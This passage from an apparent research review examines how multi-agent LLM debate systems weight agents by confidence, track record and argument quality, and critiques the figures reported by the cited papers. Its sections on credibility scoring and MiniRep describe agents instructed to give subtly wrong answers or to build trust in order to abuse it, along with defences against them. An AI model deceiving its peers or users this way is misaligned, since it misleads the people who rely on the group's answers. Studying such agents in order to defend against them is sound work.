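| Count the agents | 1 | 2 | B |
| Add the confidences | 0.95 | 1.20 | B |
| Take the highest confidence | 0.95 | 0.60 | A |
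| Add the log-odds | 2.94 | 0.81 | A |

Log-odds weights are the best choice for independent voters of known accuracy. Here they favour the single agent, whose score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The other two agents have odds of 1.5 to 1 each, which multiply to only 2.25 to 1. If all three scores are accurate and the agents err independently, A is right with probability 0.89.

A is the better choice only if the agent is right more than 69% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.95. If its confidence were inflated by the 28.8 points that Lin and Hooi found for GPT-4o-mini on MATH, its real accuracy would be about 66%, and B would be the better choice. But if the other two agents always answer alike, their answers count as only one piece of evidence, and the threshold falls to 60%.

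Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more options, because two agents are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by accident. With four options and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, the single agent must be right more than 87% of the time to outweigh the pair. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, the threshold is 95.3%, so the pair narrowly wins even if the single agent's confidence of 0.95 is accurate. These thresholds don't hold when the agents share a misconception.

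### Showing the scores to peers

In *ReConcile* (2023), an early system of this kind, different models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and each then reads its peers' answers with the scores beside them. The instructions, reproduced in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), tell an agent to change its answer if another agent's reasoning is more convincing. The final vote weights each answer by its recalibrated score. In the *ReConcile* experiments, this vote beat both an unweighted vote and taking the most confident agent's answer. Lin and Hooi object that *ReConcile* applies the same fixed correction to every model, though models differ in how much they overstate their confidence.

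DebUnc (Yoffe et al.) estimates confidence from token probabilities instead. It gained one or two points with Mistral-7B, but the 95% intervals were ±1–2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

Lin and Hooi test calibration more thoroughly with their system, ConfMAD. GPT-4o-mini debates either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 for two rounds after the first answers. They prompt each agent to pay special attention to its opponent's confidence score, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. They ran both pairs on four benchmarks, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems). Averaging their eight results for each version gives the following accuracies.

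| Calibration | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Platt scaling | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | not applicable |
| Histogram binning | 75.1% | 74.1% |

The same debates averaged 72.7% without scores, so even raw scores helped. Platt scaling roughly doubled the gain from token probabilities. Stated confidence was less useful after histogram binning than in its raw form.

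Part of the gain could come from the final choice, since without scores the system settled disagreements between the two agents at random. But with Platt scaling and token probabilities, the accuracy of the agents' own final answers also rose by 3.2 points on average, almost as much as the system's 3.3 points, so most of the improvement happened during the debate. No agent revised alone under the same instructions, so it is less clear that peers' scores caused the improvement. Lin and Hooi also didn't compare ConfMAD with a vote over several samples. On BIGGSM, Phi-4 answering alone scored 76.0%, better than any version of its debate with GPT-4o-mini.

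Lin and Hooi also report how often the agent with the right answer had the higher confidence score, counting only cases where exactly one agent was right and the two scores differed. For GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, with token probabilities and Platt scaling, this happened in 263 of 394 cases (67%) among the first answers. This figure is closely relevant to weighting because, unlike the pooled figures in the earlier table, it compares two answers to the same question.

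After one round of debate, the figure fell to 100 of 174 (57%). Without calibration, it fell from 61% to 27%, so the wrong agent was usually more confident. Across both kinds of score, the figure fell in 14 of the 16 settings that used Platt scaling. It may have fallen because Lin and Hooi fitted the corrections only to first answers, or because the easier disagreements had already been settled, leaving those in which a wrong agent was hard to persuade.

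An independent test found little benefit from showing scores to peers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* reran both systems with pairs of small open models and one round of debate. The table shows the change in F1, a measure similar to accuracy, compared with the better of the two models answering alone.

| | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
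| Plain debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| ConfMAD, stated scores | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| DebUnc | −20.3 | −11.7 | −10.9 | −4.0 | +2.4 |
| Weighted vote, scores hidden from peers | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |

BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, VAST and EZStance ask what position a text takes, and HatEval asks whether a text is hateful. ConfMAD did about as well as plain debate on every benchmark. The models were smaller than Lin and Hooi's and the tasks were more ambiguous, but the confidence scores made no difference even on MMLU, which both studies used.

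### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues train agents first to state accurate scores and then to use their peers' scores.

For the first skill, an agent that states confidence $w$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, receives a reward proportional to

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability $q$ earns $q\log w + (1-q)\log(1-w)$ on average, which is highest when $w = q$. If it is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns −0.67 on average and stating 0.95 earns −1.23. Exaggeration is costly because a confident mistake carries a very large penalty.

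On ordinary benchmark questions, the model was so often right with a confidence of 10 that its attempts provided few contrasts for training. Training worked better after Zhu and colleagues switched to harder questions, which the model answered correctly about half the time.

In the second stage, an agent sees its peers' answers, reasoning and scores, and is rewarded for both a correct revised answer and an accurate new score. At first the agents learned to ignore their peers and output only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This encourages agents to mention their peers, but an agent can use those words without giving the scores any weight. The correctness reward also encourages the use of scores only indirectly, since an agent can earn it by solving the question itself or by judging its peers' reasoning.

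Diversity-aware initialisation is a separate change that affects which answers enter the debate. It draws ten answers from the model and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. If seven of the ten say A, two say B and one says C, the five must include all three, so A gets at most three places. This helps when B or C is right, but weakens A's lead when A is right.

Zhu and colleagues report that the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. The increase looks too large. A single answer from this model is right about 75% of the time on the four benchmarks used for training, so four more answers added only about four points. Each further answer should add less than the one before, so another five should add at most about five points, for a limit of about 84% with ten answers, unless the single-answer and five-answer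 figures cover different questions.

The next table compares the versions, each with five agents. The averages cover GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: average | MMLU | GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B: average | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over first answers | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.335 | 0.685 | 0.711 | 0.290 |
| Plain debate | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.316 |
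| Diverse first answers, no training | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.334 | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.321 |
| Diverse, trained without confidence reward | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.353 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Trained with confidence reward | 0.755 | 0.769 | 0.350 | 0.709 | 0.720 | 0.352 |
| Diverse, trained with confidence reward | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.361 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.352 |

The confidence-trained agents clearly beat plain debate, but for Qwen they beat the vote by only half a point on MMLU and by about seven questions on GPQA (0.350 against 0.335). Llama gained more, including six points on GPQA. Neither GPQA nor ARC-Challenge was part of the training, so the gains in accuracy carried over to new tasks. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the confidence scores stayed calibrated on those two tasks.

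Diverse first answers didn't help everywhere. With them but without training, both models scored more than two points below the vote on MMLU. The method also uses ten samples, so a vote over ten would be a fairer comparison than one over five.

Comparison with a version trained without a confidence reward shows how much the confidence scores add. Zhu and colleagues write that confidence beats this version on every dataset, but in their own results Qwen scored 0.353 on GPQA without the reward and 0.350 with it, and Llama did better without it on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Those comparisons are uneven because only the version without the reward started from diverse answers. When both versions start that way, scores are higher with the reward on all six benchmarks for Qwen and five of six for Llama, by an average of 2.0 and 0.9 points respectively. This is reasonable evidence that the reward helps,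 but not that agents use their peers' scores as weights.

Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the answers in their voting comparison came from the original model or the trained one. Training for calibration raised accuracy on hard questions by only about one point, but the second stage rewards correct answers directly and could have raised it further. If the vote used the original model, some of debate's lead over voting may come from more accurate agents rather than from better debate. A vote over the trained model's first answers would separate the two effects.

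In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen agents the first answers from an ordinary debate, so both debates started from the same answers. The trained agents corrected more mistakes and kept more correct answers than the agents in the ordinary debate. Better first answers can't explain that result, but the trained agents might still have been better at solving the questions during revision.

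### Using confidence to decide whether to debate

A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones is a poor way to weight peers' responses, but it can be used to decide when a debate is worth holding. Yoa and colleagues use confidence this way in their 2026 system, LASE. One agent, the leader, first answers alone. The system then checks the least probable token in the leader's answer and the token at which the model was most uncertain between alternatives. If neither suggests too much uncertainty, the system keeps the leader's answer without a debate.

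If the leader's confidence in its answer is too low, a critic challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a second agent offers hints, and a third may then act as an expert adviser. The helpers are told not to give the final answer. The system assigns no numerical weights to peers and stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough.

The results below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

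| | Gemini-2.0-Flash: accuracy | Tokens per question | GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate, three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

LASE and the vote differ in accuracy by four questions for Gemini and two for GPT-4.1-mini, so LASE's main advantage is that it used about a quarter of the vote's tokens or less. When Yoa and colleagues ran LASE five times with Gemini and took a vote over the results, accuracy reached 88.0% with about the same number of tokens as the ordinary vote.

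GPT-4.1-mini alone scored higher on a set of only the hardest MATH problems (79.8%) than on the mixed set (73.0%). The prompt required a plain number as the answer, so the answer format may have affected the results. Yoa and colleagues also didn't test a leader that reconsiders alone when it is uncertain, which might recover some of the gain without peers.

The main weakness is that confident answers can be wrong. On MATH-500, answers whose least probable token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong and could skip debate. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors in order to save tokens. They argue that a leader this confident is hard to correct through criticism, and that helpers built from the same model often make the same mistake. If they are right, confidence-based selection leaves most shared mistakes uncorrected, but a full debate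 wouldn't correct many of them either.

### Herding and repeated confidence

Agents can give a confident peer too much weight. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o-mini changed its answer after seeing one from a peer. It defined the peer's perceived confidence as the probability GPT-4o-mini had assigned to the peer's answer beforehand. The model switched most often when it was unsure of its own answer and already found the peer's plausible. It switched in 48% of cases on average when the peer gave the model's second choice, and in 29% when the peer gave its least likely choice. Following the second choice also lowered accuracy on factual questions.

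The peer in this experiment stated no confidence score, so the results don't show how agents respond to a stated 0.95. Cho and colleagues did vary the peer's supposed credentials, which changed how often the model switched answers even though they provided no evidence about which answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the model switched 72% of the time when the peer was presented as an expert in the question's field and 46% when presented as an expert in another field. A high confidence score may have a similar effect whether or not it is deserved.

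One of Lin and Hooi's transcripts shows an agent treating a confidence score as a reason to agree. GPT-4o-mini first changes its answer about crops in ancient China for a good reason: its peer points out that maize comes from the Americas. In the next round, it adds that it "must align" with the peer because of a confidence score of 92, although the peer had never shown a score above 85. The final answer was right, but the same deference would also have favored a wrong answer given with high confidence.

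Telling agents to resist their peers doesn't seem to work. Cho and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be stubborn or to be agreeable, and on MMLU-Pro it changed its answer 55% of the time in both cases. How the peers' answers were presented mattered much more. A format that gave peers weak credentials, left out their reasons and listed agreeing peers first cut the rate to 36%, but all five agents were right on slightly fewer questions (16% compared with 18%).

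Confidence can also grow through repetition alone. If two agents are each 0.6 confident in the same answer and treat each other's view as independent evidence, each multiplies the odds and reaches 0.69. In the next round, both see a peer at 0.69 and move to 0.84, and after a third round both are at 0.96. They have learned nothing new since the first exchange, yet each is now more confident than the lone agent at 0.95 in the earlier example. In Zhu and colleagues' transcript about the phase of the Moon, every confidence score was 2 or 3 out of 10 before the exchange, and the agent that switched to the correct answer then stated 8.

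Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of 120 papers. One early, confident mistake can produce apparent broad agreement, and a rule that uses only votes and confidence scores can't distinguish this from independent agreement. They describe a possible test by Huang and colleagues, which checks whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing its peers' messages and gives less weight to votes that depended on them. Lin, Lan and colleagues didn't run debates, but in their experiments on agents carrying out tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than knowing which step the agent had reached.

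A simpler correction is to discount the combined evidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* adds the agents' log-odds and multiplies the total by a factor fitted to labelled questions. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so the agents' scores carried about two thirds as much evidence as independent scores would. The discount made the system's reported confidence more accurate, but it can't change which answer wins because it shrinks the evidence for both sides equally. Stopping two agents that repeat each other from outweighing a third would require discounting only those two.

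Hiding the scores from peers prevents agents from deferring to a number. In the last row of the table comparing ConfMAD with plain debate, agents exchanged only their reasoning, and the system then held a weighted vote over their first and revised answers. This avoided nearly all the losses on the ambiguous tasks, though it did slightly worse than plain debate on MMLU. Keeping the first answers in the vote may matter as much as hiding the scores, because a correct first answer still counts after its agent has abandoned it.

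## Weighting by past performance

An agent's record describes how well it did on earlier questions, whereas a confidence score describes the answer it has just given, so the agent can't improve its record just by sounding sure. To turn a record into a weight, a designer has to choose which outcome to record, which tasks to include, how quickly to discount old results, and what weight to give an agent without a record.

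### A credibility score for each agent

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score between 0 and 1 and update it after each question. A newcomer starts at 0.5. The group's final answer earns a reward $r$ between −1 (misleading) and 1 (good), and agent $i$'s score $s_i$ changes according to its contribution $k_i$ to that answer:

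$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\,(1 + \eta\,k_i\,r),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

If the agents answer separately, $k_i$ is a Shapley value, which averages how much the reward changes when agent $i$'s answer is added to each possible group of the other agents' answers. If the agents exchange messages, computing it would require a new debate for every group, so a judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads the messages and estimates each agent's contribution.

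The paper's worked examples fit a slightly different rule from its formula. Under the formula, a failed answer can never raise an agent's score. In the examples, agents that contributed nothing to a failed answer gained 2%, those with a contribution of 0.4 lost 2%, and those with 0.2 barely changed. These changes match $\eta = 0.1$ with $k_i - 0.2$ in place of $k_i$, where 0.2 is the average share among five agents. At a loss of 2% per failure, a score takes about 34 failures to halve. Old results keep their full effect, although later ones can offset them.

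The score measures an agent's contribution, which isn't the same as whether its answer was correct. In one example, the group answered C when the correct answer was D. The agent that lost the most credibility had ended on D, while another that answered C throughout kept its score. The judge may have penalized the first agent for what it said earlier in the exchange.

The system uses the scores mainly when it combines the final answers. It can give a coordinator model the scores along with the answers. Alternatively, it can convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, average the embeddings using the scores as weights, and return the answer closest to that average.

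Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of a small model, with three copies in each group told to give subtly wrong answers. In the results below, the agents exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links, and a coordinator then answered with or without the scores.

| Accuracy, without → with scores | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% |
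| Mistral-7B | 6.0% → 12.0% | 12.0% → 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43.0% |

The scores helped in every case, whereas weighting by agreement could hardly help when most agents are unreliable. But a plain majority vote did even better on GSM8K. Agents instructed to mislead sometimes ended on the correct answer, and the judge made mistakes when assigning credit for mathematical reasoning. The MMLU results are also hard to interpret. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that unweighted strategies never exceeded 24% there, even with only one unreliable agent out of five. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so something besides the unreliable agents must have lowered those strategies' accuracy.

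The results depend heavily on the judge. When Llama-3.2-3B replaced GPT-4o mini in that role, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on GSM8K fell by 54%. On a sample of 50 programming problems, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, and the weighted system solved 12% to 16% of the problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any exchange. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that if the judge has to be this capable, it might be better to give it the task directly, but their baselines don't include GPT-4o mini answering alone.

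### Fading and newcomers

Other rules use a record of each agent's own results. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The Beta rule starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then counts all results equally. A fixed-rate average moves 15% of the way toward each new result. The paper's own system, MiniRep, keeps two records of quality. The long-term record starts at 0.30 and gives that value the weight of 12 earlier results. The recent record moves 30% of the way toward a worse result but only 8% of the way toward a better one.

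Suppose an agent is right on its first 20 tasks and then wrong on five, and count each result as 1 or 0.

| | Newcomer | After 20 right | After 5 more, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Fixed-rate average | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| MiniRep, long-term | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| MiniRep, recent | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

After the five errors, this agent still scores far higher than a newcomer under the Beta rule, but slightly lower than one under the fixed-rate average. MiniRep lowers an agent's weight when its recent record falls below its long-term one. It also gives agents a low starting value, so an agent that joins later has little influence until it builds a good record.

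An agent's record is noisy if older results lose weight quickly. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the fixed-rate average fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is too much to reliably distinguish that agent from one that is right 60% of the time. Counting 100 results equally reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05, but the record then responds slowly when an agent's accuracy changes.

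Multiplicative weights, the classical method that uses each agent's full history, starts all agents with equal weights and reduces an agent's weight after each mistake. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) uses it as the reference for tracking reliability over time, alongside a rule that uses only the previous round's feedback. Researchers judge such methods by regret, which is how much worse they do than always following the best single agent. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy if even the best agent is often wrong.

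These rules, like log-odds weights, can help little when the agents are identical copies of one model, because the copies' records converge over enough questions. A record can distinguish the copies only if it depends on the question or on what each copy has said about it.

### A record drawn from similar debates

Jin and colleagues build such a record in R2-MAD, their September 2026 system. Three agents with fixed personas, such as a theoretical economist and an empirical researcher, debate for three rounds, and each has its own memory.

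1. **Building the memory.** Before testing, the agents debate questions with known answers. After each debate, every agent stores a case for each round except the first, independent one. The case contains the question, the agent's previous response, a short summary of the debate, the level of consensus, all the responses, and whether each was correct.
2. **Retrieving cases.** During a new debate, the system finds the stored cases most similar to the current situation and selects a smaller set from them, one at a time.
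3. **Estimating reliability.** For each peer, the system checks how often that peer was right in the selected cases, counting a case more if the peer's response then resembles its response now.
4. **Labelling responses.** The agent reads the selected cases and its peers' responses, which carry the high and low labels described earlier (above 0.55 and below 0.45).

The level of consensus affects the second step. If $C$ is the share of agents giving the most popular answer, each candidate case $e$ gets the score

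$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(e,\text{now})\,r(e) - (1-\lambda)\max_{e'}\mathrm{sim}(e,e'), \qquad \lambda = 1 - 0.9\,C,$$

where $r(e)$ is 1 if the past debate ended well for the agent and 0 otherwise, and $e'$ ranges over the cases already selected. The first part favours relevant successes and the second penalises repetition. Debates stop once all three agents agree, so in practice $\lambda$ is 0.7 when they all differ and 0.4 when two agree.

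Suppose one candidate is a success with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to a case already selected, and another is a failure with a similarity of 0.3 to that case. When the agents give three different answers, the success scores higher, at 0.29 against −0.09. When two agents agree, the failure scores higher, at −0.18 against −0.22. Favoring failures in this situation is meant to remind agents of times when a similar majority was wrong. But the formula leaves out a failure's relevance, so it selects failures because they differ from the cases already selected, not because they resemble the present mistake.

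In symbols, agent $i$'s estimate of peer $j$'s reliability is

$$c_{j,i} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{sim}(z_j, z_{j,k})\,\zeta_{j,k}}{\sum_k \mathrm{sim}(z_j, z_{j,k})},$$

where $z_j$ is the peer's current response, $z_{j,k}$ is its response in case $k$, and $\zeta_{j,k}$ is 1 if that response was correct and 0 if not. With similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, a peer that was right in the first and third cases scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65 and gets the high label. If it was right only in the second, it scores 0.35 and gets the low one. Because the memory leaves out the first, independent answers, an agent that usually copies a correct peer can earn as good a record as the peer it copies.

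### What a weight below one does to a wrong majority

Jin and colleagues add the weight to Estornell and Liu's model as an exponent on the term for each peer's response. If $m$ agents share a misconception and each has a weight $\alpha$ below one, their combined influence grows with $\alpha m$ instead of $m$.

In the earlier example of that model, three wrong responses at full weight cut an agent's belief in the right concept from 0.80 to 0.33. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the belief falls only to 0.59. But six wrong responses at half weight have the same effect as three at full weight, so the lower weight reduces the effect of a large wrong majority but doesn't eliminate it.

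The result assumes that the mistaken agents have low weights. If a correct majority had low weights, the other agents would likewise move toward it more slowly. Jin and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gain in accuracy. The bound is a term proportional to the shift in log-odds minus an error term that can grow with the square of the shift, so it guarantees little when the shift is large.

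Agents may also fail to act on a label in a prompt, which doesn't directly change a response's weight the way an exponent does. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told who the expert was. They compromised between views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more.

### Results of weighting by similar debates

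The table shows average accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems, the economics and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, and TruthfulQA. All three models are small and date from 2024 or 2025.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over nine answers (self-consistency) | 0.593 | 0.706 | 0.476 |
| Ordinary debate | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.484 |
| Past cases in the prompt, no weights | 0.585 | 0.768 | 0.490 |
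| Weights, no past cases in the prompt | 0.576 | 0.782 | 0.484 |
| Full R2-MAD | 0.607 | 0.780 | 0.505 |

Jin and colleagues print 0.479 for Gemma without weights, but the four scores behind that figure average 0.490.

Weights alone added 0 to 1.1 points to ordinary debate. They seem to work better alongside the past cases, where they added 1.2 to 2.2 points. With Qwen3-8B, weights alone did about as well as the full system, although Jin and colleagues write that the full system was better. The difference is about three questions out of 753, so the past cases probably added nothing for that model.

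With Qwen2.5-7B, the full system answered about 11 more questions correctly than the vote. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two methods differed in correctness on fewer than about 32 questions, which is unlikely when each missed around 300. The vote also used fewer tokens (5,750 per economics question, against about 7,660 for R2-MAD including its summaries), so a fair comparison would have been a vote over 12 answers.

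A single agent that read past cases from the same memory matched R2-MAD on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B but scored lower in the other three settings tested, so R2-MAD's advantage doesn't come only from access to solved examples. Adjusting retrieval to the level of consensus mattered less. R2-MAD averaged 0.663 with this adjustment, 0.657 with the best fixed setting and 0.635 with cases chosen at random.

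Jin and colleagues also tested larger models but did not compare R2-MAD with voting in those tests. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 0.702 under ordinary debate to 0.717 under R2-MAD. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.648 to 0.661.

The effect of the weights is clearer on questions where the first majority was wrong. The next table gives the rates for Qwen2.5-7B agents without and with the weights.

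| | Harmful flips | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.294 → 0.222 | 0.095 → 0.127 |
| Economics | 0.148 → 0.157 | 0.075 → 0.172 |
| Engineering | 0.410 → 0.255 | 0.173 → 0.164 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.269 → 0.208 | 0.089 → 0.103 |

On engineering questions, the weights kept many correct agents from switching to wrong answers but did not lead more of the wrong agents to correct themselves. On economics questions they did the reverse. Across three models and four benchmarks, the rates of harmful flips (right to wrong) and corrections (wrong to right) each improved in nine of 12 cases. Some of the exceptions were large. With Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, harmful flips rose from 0.222 to 0.294 and corrections fell from 0.133 to 0.079.

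Final accuracy on these questions also rose. For Qwen2.5-7B on engineering, it was 27.10% with R2-MAD and 17.42% with ordinary debate, which fits 42 and 27 correct answers out of 155. But Jin and colleagues chose the questions because the first majority in ordinary debate was wrong. If R2-MAD started from fresh first answers, some of those answers would have been right by luck, which would bias the comparison in its favour. The flip rates avoid this problem because the answers used to choose the questions came from neither of the versions being compared.

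### Good records and wrong answers

An agent with a strong record can still give a wrong answer, either by mistake or because it has built up trust in order to abuse it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the centre of a circle. Three agents with strong records give the wrong point and seven others give the right one. The wrong answer wins if each of the three has more than 2.33 times the weight of each of the seven.

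MiniRep therefore adjusts the weight from an agent's record, $w^{\text{hist}}$, before every vote:

$$w = w^{\text{hist}}\, e^{\,3(q - \tilde q)\, -\, 8\rho}.$$

Here $q$ is the estimated quality of the current answer, $\tilde q$ is the median quality in the group, and $\rho$ measures signs of manipulation. The quality estimate combines agreement among the answers with the output of a small verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognise correct answers. If the three wrong answers in the example are 0.3 below the median in quality and the right ones are at the median, the three agents that gave them need 5.7 times the weight of each of the others to win, even with no sign of manipulation.

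Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents drawn from seven commercial models, including Qwen-Max, Kimi and DeepSeek, on 100 tasks per benchmark. The agents voted without debating, so the results apply only to weighting votes. MiniRep and the history-based rules select seven of the ten agents for each vote. The table gives accuracy on MATH, averaged over four mixtures of strong and weak models.

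| | All agents honest | Up to three dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, ten agents | 59.25% | 43.75% |
| Plain vote, seven chosen at random | 56.25% | 43.48% |
| Fixed-rate average | 54.75% | 53.85% |
| Beta rule | 55.25% | 54.37% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% |

Records of past performance protected the group well against dishonest agents. But when every agent was honest, all five history-based systems scored between 51.75% and 56.00%, and none beat the plain vote or even a vote among seven agents chosen at random. This may be partly because the systems learned from the verifier's estimates instead of the true answers.

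MiniRep's lead on MATH probably comes more from checking the current answer than from the record of past performance, because only MiniRep could use the verifier before the vote. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems and didn't test the verifier without the record. The verifier was also fairly imprecise. It rated about 98% of the deliberately corrupted MATH answers as low quality, but gave the same rating to about 45% of the others, some of which were wrong, though not deliberately corrupted.

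Outside mathematics, MiniRep's results with honest agents were mixed. It scored 77.75% on HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, compared with 79.50% for the plain vote. On GoEmotions, where the task is to identify the emotions in a short text, it beat the plain vote by a quarter of a point on exact matches but trailed it by two points on a measure that gives partial credit. With dishonest agents and only weaker models in the group, MiniRep scored 35.71% on MATH, slightly below the Beta rule's 36.04%.

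### Copies of one model

Several copies of a strong model can all earn good records and then make the same mistake. MiniRep limits their combined weight. If the largest weight among $m$ copies is $p$, their total can't exceed

$$p\,\big[1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m} - 1)\big].$$

Three copies with equal weights therefore count at most 1.11 times as much as one, and ten copies 1.32 times.

With this cap, the three agents that always agreed in the earlier example no longer outvote the more accurate independent agent. Their total log-odds weight falls from 1.22 to 0.45, below the independent agent's 0.85.

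The right size for a cap depends on how closely the copies' errors are correlated. By the usual formula for correlated votes, three copies are worth 1.11 independent voters when the correlation is about 0.85. If the correlation is lower, the cap discards useful evidence. Batra found that three copies of a model came to count as roughly one independent voter over a long debate, but stayed substantially more independent when they reconsidered alone. A tight cap therefore suits answers given after debate better than first answers, although MiniRep's tests used first answers. When all the agents are copies of one model, the cap shrinks every weight equally, so it doesn't affect the result.

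### Labels, stale records and changes of field

Any record of past performance needs a signal of which answers were right. Jin and colleagues built memories from 633 labelled economics questions and 727 labelled engineering questions. They note that a verifier or the results of running code could replace the labels, but any errors in that signal would carry over into the record. A memory built from systematically mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus, so they recommend auditing it before any consequential use.

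The number of labels needed depends on how close the agents are in accuracy. If two agents are right 70% and 60% of the time and err independently, it takes about 170 labelled questions before the expected gap between them equals its 95% margin of error. Useful weights may need fewer, since confusing two nearly equal agents has little effect on the result. *Best-of-∞* (2025) found that, in votes without debate, weights learned from a small number of known answers could make a mixture of models beat its best member. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) reduces the number of labels by requesting feedback on a model only after a set number of uses. Requesting it after every tenth use requires a tenth of the labels, but a model that gets worse then keeps its old weight for longer.

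Records also become outdated when the tasks change. R2-MAD's memory stays fixed during testing, and Jin and colleagues expect it to become less useful as new tasks differ more from those it was built on. They drew their training and test questions from the same benchmarks, so their results don't show how quickly this happens. Replacing a model with a newer version raises a similar problem, because the old record describes a different system.

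A single record for all subjects can mislead even if nothing has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' rankings of seven models, Kimi and MiniMax came first and second on MATH but sixth and seventh on both programming and emotion labelling. Weights based on programming results would therefore be lowest for the two best models for mathematics. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) learns voting weights with a guaranteed limit on regret, but reports that its method doesn't use the context of a question. Keeping a separate record for each field would avoid the error, but each field would need its own labels. At 170 questions a field, distinguishing the two agents above in ten fields would take 1,700 labelled questions.

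## Weighting by the quality of the argument

An agent with a good record can still give an unsound argument. Weighting by quality means judging the reasoning itself, regardless of which agent wrote it or how confident that agent was. In principle, this can give different weights to identical copies of one model, and it can favour a lone agent when the majority's reasoning contains an error. The argument can be assessed by the agent that reads it, by another model, or by a check outside the models, such as running a program.

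### Whether agents follow the better argument unaided

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, three agents solve logic puzzles in which every player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents first assign a role to every player, then discuss one player at a time and may revise that player's role. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rated the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. When agents followed an argument rated 3 or 4, whether their own or a peer's, they ended with the correct role more than 90% of the time. When they didn't follow such an argument, they were correct less than 55% of the time for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

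The gap is large but hard to interpret. An agent that was right from the start and stuck with its own highly rated argument counts as a success, so the figures don't measure persuasion alone. DeepSeek-R1 may also have rated arguments highly because they reached the right role, which would link high ratings to correct answers regardless of how the agents behaved.

Good arguments from the strong model gpt-5-mini seemed to help its teammates less than good arguments from the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. In eight-player puzzles, gpt-5-mini's teammates ended up correct 80% of the time, compared with 93% for gpt-4.1-mini's. The paper's explanation is that weak agents can't recognise a good argument. But the two models debated in different teams, and gpt-4.1-mini's teammates included the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have solved more puzzles by itself.

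Batra measured how much of a peer's influence comes from its reasoning. In cases where at least one peer disagreed with the agent, Batra showed the agent the peers' full responses, only their final answers, only their reasoning, or nothing. The table gives the agent's shift from its own answer toward the peer's, compared with seeing nothing. The scale is logarithmic, so a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

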